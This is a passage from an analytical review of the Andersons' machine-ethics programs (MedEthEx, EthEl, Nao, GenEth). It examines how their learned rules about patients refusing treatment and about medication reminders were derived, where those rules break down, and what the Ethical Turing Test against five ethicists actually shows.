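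A different rule would have fitted the training cases just as well. Under this rule, health workers should try again whenever a refusal is not fully autonomous and the differentials for harm and benefit add up to at least 4 in favor of trying again. Otherwise, they should accept the refusal. The total is 2 in the virus case and 4 in both the cancer and facial growth cases, so the rule gives the right verdict in each. It gets only one of all 18 cases wrong, the one with some harm at stake and no benefit.

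The four training cases cannot show whether the learned rule is better than the alternative, which treats harm and benefit alike. This matters because Anderson and colleagues write that the learned rule supports Ross's view that harming people is worse than failing to help them. The ethicists' verdict on the one disputed case does favor Ross, but the program reached that verdict through its preference for restricting few duties, not by learning from its examples.

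More recent systems can also learn a wrong rule when their examples don't rule it out. In *ALBI*, Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026) had large language models propose rules and tested them in the logic-programming language Prolog. With each of three models, the system solved all 30 standard tasks, usually at the first attempt. Popper, a conventional program, also solved all 30 and was faster. But on one task with no negative examples, a language model simplified a correct rule into an incorrect one that still passed every test. MedEthEx was better protected against this error because swapping the actions in each positive example produced a negative one.

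Those negative examples keep the rule from contradicting itself only within the refusal dilemma, where preventing harm and doing good always favor the same action. Suppose a patient has no preference between two medicines, one that would prevent some harm and another that would significantly improve the patient's life. Clause 3 ranks the first medicine higher, with differentials of +2, –4, 0, and clause 4 ranks the second higher, with –2, +4, 0. The rule therefore ranks each medicine above the other. This happens in 151 of the 729 possible combinations of differentials, counting the one in which all three are zero. None of the 151 can arise when a patient refuses treatment, but anyone using the rule for other medical decisions would have to train it further. Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether it worked in other dilemmas with the same three duties.

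The verdicts used to train and check the program came from Buchanan and Brock's discussion of similar cases and from the project's own ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues describe as reflecting a general consensus. The test therefore shows that the program could extend one set of opinions, but not that other ethicists share them. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) describes the Andersons' systems as deriving rules from biomedical ethicists' intuitions, which makes the source sound broader than it was.

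Buchanan and Brock hold that the more dangerous a decision is, the more competence a patient needs to make it, so a patient may be competent to agree to a life-saving treatment but not to refuse it. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* disagrees, arguing that anyone competent to consent to a treatment must also be competent to refuse it.

MedEthEx applies only to patients already judged competent, so using it does not require settling this dispute. But its users face a similar question when they decide whether a patient's understanding is "sufficient". If the standard rises with the danger, a patient with a vague grasp of the facts might score +2 when refusing a cough medicine but only +1 when refusing a lifesaving operation. The doctor would then try again in the second case. If the standard stays the same, both refusals could score +2 and the doctor would accept both. Two hospitals using the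 same program and the same rule could therefore treat the second patient differently.

### The claim of discovery

In 2009, Anderson and Anderson wrote that they believed the principle "has never before been explicitly stated", although it was "clearly implicit" in the ethicists' judgments. They presented it as evidence that machine learning can discover new and useful principles in ethics.

A principle can be both implicit and new. People follow the grammar of their language long before anyone writes it down, and the linguist who first states a rule has discovered something. Stating an ethical rule also lets ethicists look for cases where it gives the wrong answer, and lets a hospital compare it with what its doctors do.

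But before the program started, people had chosen the three duties, defined the levels of each, decided what counts as a fully autonomous decision and picked the training cases. The program only had to find a few thresholds. Anyone who writes the 18 verdicts in a table can see the same rule within minutes, since one column contains only "accept" and the other contains "try again" in all but two rows.

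The method would be more valuable with more duties. Ross's seven, scored on the same scale, give 4,782,969 possible combinations of differentials, too many for anyone to find a pattern in a table. A principle learned from a problem of that size would be a more convincing discovery, but it would require many more agreed verdicts. Anderson and colleagues intended to add the duty of justice and to try other fields, such as law, business and journalism, where agreed verdicts are harder to find than in medicine.

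The general idea behind the rule is also older than MedEthEx. Philosophers call it soft paternalism, the view that people may interfere with someone's choice for that person's own good only if the choice is not sufficiently voluntary. MedEthEx's rule adds that any harm is enough to justify another conversation, but a benefit has to be large. The threshold for benefit follows from the virus and facial growth cases. The training cases do not determine the threshold for harm, so the program got it right by luck.

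## Demonstrations with a medication-reminding robot

MedEthEx only gives advice, which a health worker can ignore. The Andersons' eldercare program, EthEl, uses the same rule but acts on it by reminding patients to take their medicine and reporting serious refusals to an overseer. Anderson and Anderson (2008) presented the prototype in *ETHEL* at a symposium on AI in eldercare in Arlington, Virginia. The Andersons then put the procedure into a small Nao robot, and later worked with Vincent Berenz on a robot that chooses among six actions.

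These demonstrations show that a learned ethical rule can run a robot, but they are weaker evidence that the rule suits this new use. MedEthEx's rule depends on whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous, but the overseer gives EthEl no information about why a patient might refuse.

### From the doctor to the robot

EthEl decides whether to remind the patient when a dose is due and, if the patient disregards a reminder, whether to notify the overseer. The Andersons considered this problem analogous to the refusal dilemma because it involves the same three duties. Notifying the overseer takes the place of trying again to change the patient's mind. EthEl could therefore use the rule that MedEthEx had derived from four verdicts about doctors, without any training of its own.

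Other reminder systems of the time took account of what a person was doing, to make their reminders more natural and efficient. The Andersons wanted the timing to depend on the duties as well, since an unnecessary reminder intrudes on the patient and a missing one may let the patient come to harm. Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, list what the overseer enters for each medicine:

- the time to take it
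- the most harm that could result from not taking it
- how long it would take for that harm to occur
- the most good that the patient can expect from taking it
- how long it would take to lose that benefit

The harm can be none, some or considerable, and the overseer gives the times in hours. EthEl uses these entries to calculate how the duty values change. Over time, the values of reminding rise and those of not reminding fall. The program issues a reminder once the rule ranks reminding above not reminding, and it decides about notification in the same way.

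MedEthEx needs a health worker to answer questions about every refusal, whereas EthEl needs a doctor to assess the medicine once and then needs only a clock. This division of labor is sensible because the doctor knows how a missed dose affects a patient, so the robot does not have to work it out.

### Three medicines

The example below is a reconstruction and not the Andersons' own. It rests on three assumptions:

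- "Some" harm or benefit is worth 1 and "considerable" is worth 2. Both scores start at 0 when the dose is due.
- The scores change at a steady rate and can take fractional values. The Andersons say only that the change depends on the maximum effect and the number of hours.
- Reminding scores –1 for autonomy and not reminding scores +1, as in MedEthEx when a refusal is not fully autonomous.

Suppose missing a dose of the first medicine causes considerable harm after four hours. Reminding gains 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 points an hour for nonmaleficence, and not reminding loses 0.5, so the duty differential grows by 1 point an hour. MedEthEx's rule requires a differential of at least 1 for harm, so EthEl reminds the patient after one hour. A second medicine prevents no harm but brings a considerable benefit, and a third brings only a slight benefit.

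| Effect of missing the dose | Growth of the differential per hour | Differential needed | First reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerable harm after four hours | 1 | 1 | After one hour |
| Considerable benefit lost after four hours | 1 | 3 | After three hours |
| Slight benefit lost after four hours | 0.5 | 3 | Never (it stops at 2) |

The order is reasonable, since a robot should be quicker to prevent harm than to secure a benefit. But the exact times are close to arbitrary. In the refusal dilemma, the differentials for harm and benefit were always even numbers, so any threshold for harm above 0 and up to 2 would have fitted MedEthEx's training cases. The program used 1 because it was the smallest whole number that worked. With a threshold of 0.1, EthEl would remind the patient after six minutes, and with a threshold of 2 it would wait two hours. The ethicists' verdicts give no reason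 to prefer either threshold, because nobody asked them about anything between "no harm" and "some harm".

Whole-number scores make the delays longer. If the program rounds down, the patient gets the first reminder about the harm-preventing medicine after two hours. The reminder about the very beneficial medicine comes after four hours, just when its benefit has gone.

The third row is more worrying. A patient who forgets to use eye drops for a mild irritation would presumably like a reminder, but the rule never allows one. The rule comes from a dilemma in which a doctor considers challenging a patient's decision. A patient who forgets a dose has not decided to skip it, so a first reminder does not challenge a decision. It may even help the patient carry out an earlier decision, in which case –1 is the wrong score for autonomy.

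Changing that score is not enough to repair the rule. If reminding and not reminding both score 0 for autonomy, the rule ranks each above the other, because one of its clauses accepts any action that sacrifices no more than a small benefit and hardly affects autonomy. A differential of 0 for autonomy cannot occur when a patient refuses treatment, so MedEthEx never had to learn to handle one, but EthEl needed some training cases about forgetful patients.

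Notification is even harder to time. In the Andersons' accounts, the scores for notifying change once the patient disregards a reminder, but the 2010 article does not specify whether they start from the level the reminder had reached or from zero. If they start from the reminder's level, the rule favors notifying the doctor as soon as the patient refuses. If they start from zero, the doctor hears about the first medicine two hours after the missed dose, which seems about right. For the second medicine, the notification would come after six hours, two hours too late to save any of the benefit. The article describes a robot that notifies the overseer when the patient could be harmed or could lose considerable benefit, and neither starting point quite produces that behavior. A separate score for notifying would help, and the later robot has one.

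### The patient's reasons

The example assumed that not reminding scores +1 for autonomy. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, which argues for a utilitarian alternative to EthEl, gives +2 in its account of the Andersons' 2008 paper. In its example, a patient named Edith is an hour late with her medicine but could safely wait a few more hours. Reminding her scores 0 for nonmaleficence, 0 for beneficence and –1 for autonomy, while not reminding her scores 0, 0, +2. As the danger grows, reminding her scores 1, 1, –1 and then 2, 2, –1.

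The zeros match the example above, but on MedEthEx's scale the +2 means that the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and MedEthEx's rule accepts such a decision whatever the patient stands to lose. If EthEl used these values with that rule, it would never remind Edith, even when her danger is greatest and the differentials for reminding her are +4, +4, –3.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* avoids this result by adding up each action's scores. At first, reminding Edith totals –1 and not reminding her totals 2, but the total for reminding her later becomes the higher one. W.D. also added up scores before its training, but the learned rule does not. The paper also concludes that EthEl would never override a fully autonomous patient. This is correct for the learned rule, but it is hard to reconcile with a program that scores every patient as fully autonomous and still issues reminders.

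The rule Anderson and Anderson published in 2010 would remove the conflict. Under it, a health care robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. MedEthEx's rule has the same two conditions but applies them only if the decision is not fully autonomous. Without that restriction, the autonomy score no longer affects the outcome, and the times in the table hold for every patient.

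The restriction was the most important part of the original rule. Without it, a health worker would have to try again in seven more of the 18 refusal cases, contradicting the ethicists each time. All seven refusals were fully autonomous. The shorter rule agrees with only 11 of the 18 verdicts. The magazine article may have left the restriction out for simplicity while the robot's software kept it. In that case, the software needed a value for the restriction, and none of the overseer's five entries provides one.

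The 2010 article assumes that the patient is a competent adult. This does not establish that a refusal is fully autonomous, because all of MedEthEx's patients were competent adults too, and only some of their refusals were fully autonomous. If anything, assuming competence is a reason to leave patients alone more often.

A better defense, which the Andersons do not give in that article, is that notifying a doctor is a milder step than trying to change the patient's mind. A robot that cannot judge a patient's reasons can report the refusal to a doctor who can. The doctor can then ask about rumors, fears or family pressure and apply MedEthEx's rule in full. Most doctors would surely want to know that a patient has stopped taking a drug that prevents a serious harm.

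This defense works well for a first refusal but badly for repeated ones. A patient who decides after careful thought to stop taking a daily pill could trigger a report every day, unless the doctor removed the pill from the program. Adding an entry to record that the doctor has discussed the refusal and accepts it would solve the problem.

The defense also doesn't cover repeated reminders. Anderson and Anderson recognize that a robot can violate a patient's autonomy by reminding too often. In the story about Edith, EthEl reminds her every five minutes for two hours, or 24 times. Each reminder scores –1, so the last counts as no more intrusive than the first.

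Michael Anderson noticed such faults in another machine. At the 2008 symposium where the Andersons presented EthEl, a panel discussed a video of a simple mobile robot that gave reminders. Anderson's post on the blog Moral Machines, *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium* (2008), describes how the robot asked a woman to show it her empty pill box and then lectured her on the importance of her medicine. Anderson thought this was paternalistic and showed little respect for her autonomy if she was a competent adult. A relative was watching over the internet, and nothing in the video indicated that the woman knew.

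EthEl's messages to a doctor raise the same question of consent, since a patient may not mind a reminder but may object strongly to a report. None of the three duties covers privacy separately, and a program that scores privacy as part of autonomy gives a refusal the same value whether the robot reports it to a stranger or to a trusted family doctor. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, argues that the three principles are too coarse for eldercare because they do not separate physical health from mental well-being and they omit dignity, bodily integrity and the privacy of the data the system collects.

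### The Nao demonstration

In 2010 the Andersons moved the program into a Nao robot, made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find a patient who needed a reminder, walk over, bring the medicine and talk with the patient. It e-mailed the overseer when necessary. It received the same five entries as EthEl and calculated its duty values the same way. The learning took place while the Andersons were designing the software, so the robot did not change its rule as it dealt with patients.

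To the Andersons' knowledge, Nao was the first robot to base its actions on an ethical principle. The claim depends on what counts as a principle. An ordinary pill dispenser that sounds an alarm after an hour also follows a rule with an ethical purpose, but its designer set the delay in advance. Nao's software calculated the delay from duty values and a general rule, so the same program could treat two medicines differently, and an engineer could trace each reminder to the duty that caused it.

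In the demonstration, the robot could choose only whether and when to remind the patient, and whether to accept a refusal or report it. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes the Nao version as a prototype. Neither this article nor the 2010 article reports a trial with patients.

Both articles also describe a much more capable imaginary robot. In the 2010 version, EthEl spends a day in an assisted-living home. It charges its batteries, offers to fetch drinks, finds a nurse for a resident in distress, brings someone medicine at 10 a.m. and returns to its corner when its batteries run low. The Andersons point out that a robot with so many tasks would need a more complicated principle than Nao's.

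The 2015 version adds a case in which a resident postpones a dose. EthEl reminds him to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later, and the robot accepts this because the benefit is small. Later, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine, so the robot reminds him again. When he ignores the reminder, the robot explains the problem to him and then tells a nurse.

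A considerate assistant might behave this way, and the behavior fits the rule, under which the robot is ready to act on any harm. It also requires more than the Nao robot's five entries, because "later" is neither agreement nor refusal, and a robot has to recognize the difference and remember it. The imaginary robot still does not ask the man why he is ignoring it.

The real demonstration shows that a learned rule can control the timing of a robot that moves around a room and speaks to people. It doesn't show that the rule is a good one, because Nao would have walked and talked just as well with a worse rule. It would take weeks or months of use with patients to learn whether they take their medicine more reliably, whether they come to resent the reminders, and how many unnecessary e-mails a doctor receives.

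### Six actions and seven duties

EthEl compares two options at a time, while the robot that the Andersons built with Berenz, of the Max Planck Institute, chooses from six actions. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) lists these as charging its batteries, reminding the patient, engaging with the patient, warning the patient, notifying the overseer, and looking for a task.

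The robot's sensors supply ten perceptions. Two concern its battery, which may be low or fully charged. Three concern whether it is time for a medicine reminder, whether the robot has reminded the patient, and whether the patient has refused. Three describe the patient, who may be engaged, may have had no interaction, or may have been immobile for a long time. The last two are whether the robot has warned the patient and whether the patient has ignored the warning.

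These perceptions determine a value for each action on each of seven duties. Three also appear in MedEthEx: to minimize harm, maximize good, and respect autonomy. The other four are to honor commitments, stay ready for work, avoid leaving the patient without interaction, and prevent the patient from staying immobile. The robot then compares the actions in pairs, using a decision principle that the Andersons developed with their later program GenEth, and carries out the action that ranks highest. It can repeat this procedure about ten times a second, so it can quickly change what it does when the patient's situation changes.

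Anderson and colleagues work through one decision, for which they give these values:

| Duty | Remind | Charge | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honor commitments | +1 | –1 | –1 | –1 | –1 | –1 |
| Stay ready | –1 | +1 | –1 | 0 | 0 | –1 |
| Maximize good | –1 | –1 | –1 | –1 | –1 | +1 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | –1 | –2 | 0 |
| Minimize harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
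| Avoid non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern fits a moment when a dose is due. The robot chooses to remind the patient, which keeps a commitment that every other action would break. The zeros for harm, interaction and immobility suggest that the patient is in no danger and has recently been active.

Subtracting the values for each other action from those for reminding gives the differences to which the principle is applied. The three duties that score 0 throughout are left out.

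| Remind compared with | Commitments | Readiness | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | +2 | –2 | 0 | 0 |
| Engage | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warn | +2 | –1 | 0 | +1 |
| Notify | +2 | –1 | 0 | +2 |
| Seek task | +2 | 0 | –2 | 0 |

Reminding beats engaging without conflict because no duty favors engaging. Compared with warning and notifying, reminding scores slightly lower on readiness but higher on commitments and autonomy. The larger conflicts are with charging and seeking a task, where one duty favors reminding by 2 and another opposes it by 2. Adding up the scores would leave all three actions tied at –1, so the principle has to put the commitment first in both cases.

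The robot could make this decision without logical rules, since any set of positive weights that gives commitments more weight than either readiness or doing good would also lead it to select the reminder. A harder test would be a case where the battery is nearly empty, a dose is due and the patient has not moved for an hour.

Anderson and Anderson explain that the principle sorts the actions into an order of preference, and that the robot may choose any action that ties for first. Sorting works only if the preferences are transitive. For example, if reminding is better than charging and charging is better than seeking a task, reminding must be better than seeking a task. A list of minimum differentials does not guarantee transitivity. MedEthEx's rule could rank each of two medicines above the other, and if a robot's principle did the same with two actions, its choice could depend on which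 one the program examined first.

The designers of a robot this small can check for this fault in advance. If each of the ten perceptions is either present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations, though many cannot occur, such as a battery that is both low and fully charged. The six actions form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair in every combination takes 15,360 comparisons. A computer could make them all in moments and report every contradiction to the ethicists. No one could do this for a robot that had to respond to everything that happens in a care home.

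The new values correct one of EthEl's mistakes. A reminder now scores 0 for autonomy, a warning –1 and a notification –2, so the robot no longer treats a simple reminder as a challenge to the patient. Notification also counts as a greater intrusion than a warning, a difference MedEthEx's scale could not represent because a doctor's second attempt at persuasion always scored –1. The duty to honor commitments reflects another of Michael Anderson's complaints about the robot in the video. That robot had promised to tell the woman when her favorite show was on, and Anderson doubted that it could handle a conflict between the promise and something more important.

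The robot can record that a patient has refused a medicine or ignored a warning, but it still has no perception of the patient's reasons, so it cannot distinguish a considered refusal from a confused one. In that respect it is no closer to MedEthEx's rule than EthEl was, even though it has more than twice as many duties.

It also cannot adapt to what different patients want. Misselhorn criticized the earlier EthEl for this, and the criticism seems to apply here too. In one of Misselhorn's examples, a care system has to decide how often to intervene when a person is not moving. People who worry that something could happen to them might welcome the attention, while those who value their independence might find it annoying. The ten perceptions describe what a patient is doing, so they would give the same duty values for a worried patient and an independent one if both had been sitting still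 for an hour.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the design in a simulated robot and a real one, both working on eldercare tasks. Its abstract mentions no trial with patients.

In a simulation, the designers can set the perceptions themselves and check whether the principle selects the right action. A physical robot has to get its perceptions from cameras, motion detection and speech, and it can get them wrong. If a patient mumbles "in a minute" and the robot registers a refusal, it may warn someone who was about to take the pill, even if the principle ranks the six actions correctly.

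## GenEth and the test against five ethicists

The decision principle in the 2017 robot came from GenEth. Unlike MedEthEx, GenEth starts with no duties and builds a list of them while an ethicist describes cases. The Andersons used it to work out principles for four kinds of dilemma, including medication reminders and refusals of treatment. They then gave 28 such dilemmas to five ethicists, who chose the program's answer 88 percent of the time. But one of the five worked on the project, and the other four split evenly on six of the questions.

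### How GenEth builds its list

Anderson and Anderson had already proposed in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (2011) that a machine could learn features, duties and decision principles through a dialogue with ethicists. In GenEth, the dialogue begins with a dilemma and two possible actions. For each case, the ethicist enters the preferable action, names the ethically relevant features, such as harm, and scores how far each feature is present or absent in each action.

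GenEth turns each feature into a duty to maximize or minimize it. The duty is to maximize a feature that is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and to minimize a feature that is absent from the better action or present in the worse one. An action that scores +2 for harm scores –2 for the duty to minimize harm.

GenEth then uses inductive logic programming, as MedEthEx does, to learn a rule of the same form. It restarts the learning whenever the ethicist adds a case. It also links each clause of the rule to the cases that support it, so a doctor who wonders why a robot reported a refusal could look up the verdict the robot was following.

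These rules do not include time or probability. Anderson and Anderson call them "meta-features", which affect the value of a feature without being features themselves, and leave them to the software that calculates the duty values. This keeps the rules simple but does not make small risks any easier to score.

### Two refusals with the same scores

GenEth's most useful addition is how it handles contradictions. In the invented example below, an ethicist is teaching the program when a robot should report a refused medicine to the overseer.

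1. **A vitamin tablet.** The ethicist names one feature, respect for autonomy, and scores reporting the refusal –1 and keeping quiet +1. The robot should keep quiet. From this one case, GenEth learns a rule under which the robot never reports anything.
2. **A heart medicine.** Missing it would be dangerous, so the ethicist wants the robot to report the refusal. But the ethicist has again scored only autonomy, and the numbers are the same as for the vitamin tablet. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist adds harm as a feature, present if the robot keeps quiet (+1) and absent if it reports (–1).
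3. **A cream for dry skin.** Without it, the patient will itch a little more. The ethicist scores harm and autonomy as in the heart case but wants the robot to keep quiet. This time both cases involve the same features, and they differ only in how bad the harm is. The ethicist widens the scale for harm, and the heart medicine now scores +2 and –2.

| Refused medicine | Minimize harm | Respect autonomy | Verdict |
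|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tablet | 0 | –2 | Keep quiet |
| Heart medicine | +4 | –2 | Report |
| Skin cream | +2 | –2 | Keep quiet |

Each differential is the score for reporting minus the score for keeping quiet. From these cases, GenEth's method produces a rule that prefers one action to another if it scores at least 3 points higher on minimizing harm, or if it scores no more than 1 point lower on autonomy and no more than 3 points lower on minimizing harm. The robot therefore reports only refusals that could cause serious harm. Under MedEthEx's rule, the robot would also report the refusal of skin cream, because any harm is sufficient when a refusal is not fully autonomous.

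Only the ethicist can explain a contradiction that GenEth finds. In the second case, the ethicist could have pointed out that the heart patient seemed confused, and GenEth would have learned a rule about confusion instead. The ethicist could also have decided that one of the verdicts was a mistake, and edited or deleted that case. That option makes GenEth closer than MedEthEx to Rawls's method, in which people sometimes revise a verdict to fit a principle.

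This flexibility lets an ethicist reconcile almost any two verdicts by naming one more feature, so consistency with the training cases is weak evidence that a rule is sound. For example, someone who wanted the robot to report difficult patients more often could add the feature "the patient is difficult" and get a consistent rule.

The article's worked example concerns a car that can take control from its driver. It starts with three features, which are preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. A case in which the driver is speeding to a hospital adds two more, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The ethicist supplies these two with the case, without a contradiction forcing their addition. Most features would probably enter the program this way in practice.

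Anderson and Anderson also considered decision trees but rejected them, partly because the tree's rule covered fewer cases outside the training data than GenEth's. But any rule is guessing about those cases, so covering more of them is an advantage only if the guesses are good.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons developed what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Alan Turing's 1950 test of machine intelligence avoided having to define intelligence, and their version similarly avoids defining "ethical". Ethicists and the program face the same dilemmas, and the program passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicists' answers. The Andersons do not specify what number would be significant.

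The test had 28 multiple-choice questions in total, on medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists gave 140 answers altogether, which makes 28 each, although the article's wording could suggest 28 questions in each domain. Seventeen of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from: four about reminders, four about refusals, three about search and rescue, and six about driving. The other 11 were new.

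| Ethicist | Answers matching the program | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Project ethicist | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| Second and third ethicists | 25 of 28 each | 89% |
| Fourth ethicist | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| Fifth ethicist | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 123 of 140 | 88% |
| The four outside ethicists | 95 of 112 | 85% |

The project ethicist's perfect score is weak evidence about the program, and the other four ethicists' 85 percent is better evidence. The Andersons themselves expected the perfect score on the training cases, though they found it reassuring on the new ones.

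All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 of the 28 questions. Their 17 disagreements were spread over the other 11, but Anderson and Anderson point out that a majority agreed with the program on each of those too. The Andersons take this as a consensus on all 28.

On six questions, this consensus depended on the project ethicist, who never dissented. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with no more than two on each, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. On the six with two dissenters, the four outside ethicists split two to two, and the project ethicist's vote made the majority for the program. Among the outside ethicists alone, the program had a majority on the other 22 questions.

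But the program could not have done any better. All four outside ethicists agreed on 17 questions, three agreed on five, and at most two agreed on the other six. Anyone could match at most (17 × 4) + (5 × 3) + (6 × 2) = 95 of their answers, and the program matched 95. The missing 15 percent comes entirely from disagreement among the ethicists, so the score might have been higher if they had agreed more with one another.

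### New questions and old ones

A program that has learned a rule from a case should get that case right, so the 11 new questions are the real test of whether it can generalize. The article's text gives no separate result for them. Given its totals, agreement among the outside ethicists on the new questions could be anywhere from 61 percent, if all 17 disagreements were about those questions, to 100 percent, if none were.

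Some of the new questions were also much harder than others. The article gives two of them, both about driving. In one, a driver who is alone in the car starts to brake for a bale of hay on the road. If the car can stop in time, taking control gains nothing and overrides the driver. This case has the same differentials as a training case in which the driver steers around an object into a clear lane, so the training data in effect already contained the answer.

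The other new question is about a driver slightly over the speed limit. The training cases included a driver far over the limit, where the car should take control, and the driver speeding to a hospital, where it should not. Neither case settles what to do about mild speeding. If mild speeding scores one step on the scale, the published rule has the car take control. Ethicists could reasonably object to that, so this question is a proper test of the rule.

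Even perfect agreement on 28 questions would not show that a rule is safe on others. The published driving rule, like MedEthEx's, can rank each of two actions above the other. For example, a child runs into the road, and the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid her. Under one clause, any action that does better at staying in lane is preferable, so the car should take control and steer back. Under another, any action that does better at preventing imminent harm is preferable, so the car should leave the driver alone. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything a driver might do, but a list of agreed answers would not reveal such a contradiction.

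The ethicists also read prepared descriptions of the cases. A question about a refused medicine has to include what the patient said and what might happen without the medicine, whereas a robot has to find this out. Somebody also has to convert each description into duty values before the program can use it. The test therefore checks how the rule weighs facts that people have already selected and scored, but not whether a robot would notice that a patient is in pain or choose the right moment to speak.

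Ethicists can also agree about what to do but disagree about why. Two ethicists might both tell a robot to report a patient's refusal, one because the patient is in danger and the other because the patient seems confused. They would disagree about a patient who is in danger but thinking clearly.

### Why the ethicists disagreed

The Andersons thought they could improve the result "by simply rewording test questions" so that the ethical features stood out more. This is plausible for some of the disagreements. One ethicist who reads that a patient refused a tablet may assume the patient had thought it through, while another assumes the patient was in a bad mood. They might agree if the question specified which it was.

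But rewording would also make the test easier. According to Anderson and Anderson, ethicists who disagree about a case may see different features in it, disagree about the degree to which a feature is present, or give the features different weights. A question that states the features and their degrees removes the first two sources of disagreement. The test would then measure only whether ethicists weigh the features the same way, and higher agreement on it would not mean that they agree more about real patients.

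GenEth could have helped to settle this. The Andersons present it as a tool for finding exactly where people disagree. If the two ethicists on each side of an evenly split question had entered the case separately, their scores would have shown whether they read the case differently or weighed the duties differently, which multiple-choice answers cannot show.

The Andersons called this the first incarnation of the test, which suggests that they had others in mind. They reported the same 140 answers again in 2015, and no other group appears to have repeated the test with new ethicists. Four outside ethicists are a very small sample, so another four could easily have disagreed on different questions.

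### Acting only where ethicists agree

In 2014 the Andersons wrote that machines should not make decisions "where there is genuine disagreement among ethicists". The 2015 version of this policy is stricter because it excludes decisions on which there is "no consensus at present", including dilemmas that ethicists have not yet considered.

They expected the policy to exclude little because they thought people were more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. Anderson and colleagues repeated this argument in 2018. It has some merit, since a robot has no plans or comforts of its own, and ethicists need not ask how much it should give up for a patient. But many medical dilemmas involve a conflict between a patient's freedom and the same patient's health, and these are just as difficult when a machine is involved.

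The policy also needs a definition of consensus. The test results show how much depends on it.

| Agreement required | Questions a machine could decide |
|---|---|
| All five ethicists | 17 of 28 |
| At least three of the four outside ethicists | 22 of 28 |
| A majority of all five | 28 of 28 |

The Andersons use the last of these standards when they describe the results. It seems too weak for a robot that acts without supervision, since two of every five experts might think the robot was doing wrong.

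A robot also cannot always avoid a decision by leaving it to a person. Suppose ethicists disagree about whether it should report a certain refusal to the doctor. Asking the doctor to decide would reveal the refusal, and doing nothing would leave it unreported. The designers have to choose a default in advance, perhaps by asking patients which refusals they would want their doctor to know about.

In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the two researchers, Michael Anderson was asked what a machine should do when two duties are almost equally strong. He answered that it could choose either one when time runs out. That is sensible if ethicists agree that both actions are acceptable. But ethicists are also most likely to disagree about close cases, and when they do, the policy would forbid the machine to choose.

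The Andersons had long held that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, because these are so controversial. In the same interview, Susan Leigh Anderson made an exception for driverless cars. She thought they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and that everyone agrees on the importance of causing the least harm. If the public could help decide what the cars should do when somebody may die, people might be more willing to accept them.

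She considered this consistent with the old position, because humans would still have made the rules that the cars follow. But humans also supply the verdicts behind every rule that GenEth learns, so by the same reasoning none of the Andersons' machines makes its own decisions, and the policy would never exclude anything. Her argument about saving lives is stronger, and it changes the position by allowing a machine to act on a contested question if keeping it out of use would do more harm.

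### What the result means for MedEthEx

The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma the Andersons built MedEthEx to handle. The Andersons reply that an autonomous system is unlikely to work in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer in the other three domains. Their policy on autonomous systems does not rule out MedEthEx, because it only advises a health worker.

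Even so, the result fits poorly with one of the Andersons' reasons for choosing medicine, which was that they believed its experts agreed. In 2021 Susan Leigh Anderson still described the refusal dilemma as one "where the ethics is clear". That may be true of the easiest cases, such as a fully autonomous refusal of a treatment that would do little good. It is harder to maintain for the whole dilemma, because a small group of ethicists disagreed more about it than about driving.

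With only four training cases, a single disputed verdict can change MedEthEx's rule a great deal. Take the cancer patient in denial, whose refusal the doctor should question under the original verdict. An ethicist might instead think that denial is his way of coping and that a few more months do not justify disturbing it. If that one verdict changes to "accept" and the other three stay the same, the learning procedure described earlier gives these clauses:

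- Accept any fully autonomous refusal.
- Accept any other refusal if at most a small benefit is at stake.
- Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and a large benefit is at stake.

The rule no longer mentions harm. The doctor would try again in three of the 18 possible cases instead of seven, and would accept a confused patient's refusal of a treatment that prevents severe harm but brings no other benefit. Hardly any ethicist would want that, and a further training case would correct it. But the original rule's emphasis on harm, which the Andersons cite in support of Ross, depends on a single verdict about one patient.

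The problem is worse for EthEl than for MedEthEx, because EthEl acts on the same rule without human approval. GenEth at least used separate training cases for medication reminders.

Anderson and Anderson suggest that future versions could attach a degree of certainty to each clause of a rule, based perhaps on the size of the majority behind its training cases. A doctor using such a system could learn that three of four ethicists would speak to the patient again, whereas MedEthEx gives only the preferable action. A doctor who doubted the advice would then know that some ethicists did too.

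## Other programs built for clinical and eldercare dilemmas

Other researchers have built programs for the same kinds of dilemma, using weights, networks and adjustable robot "characters" instead of learned logical rules. Their programs mostly reach the same verdicts as MedEthEx on refusals of treatment. But one of them took its scores and correct answers from the same source as MedEthEx, so this agreement supports MedEthEx less than independent results would. Two of the programs had trouble with the same case, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment that would save his life.

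### A weighted sum with one exception

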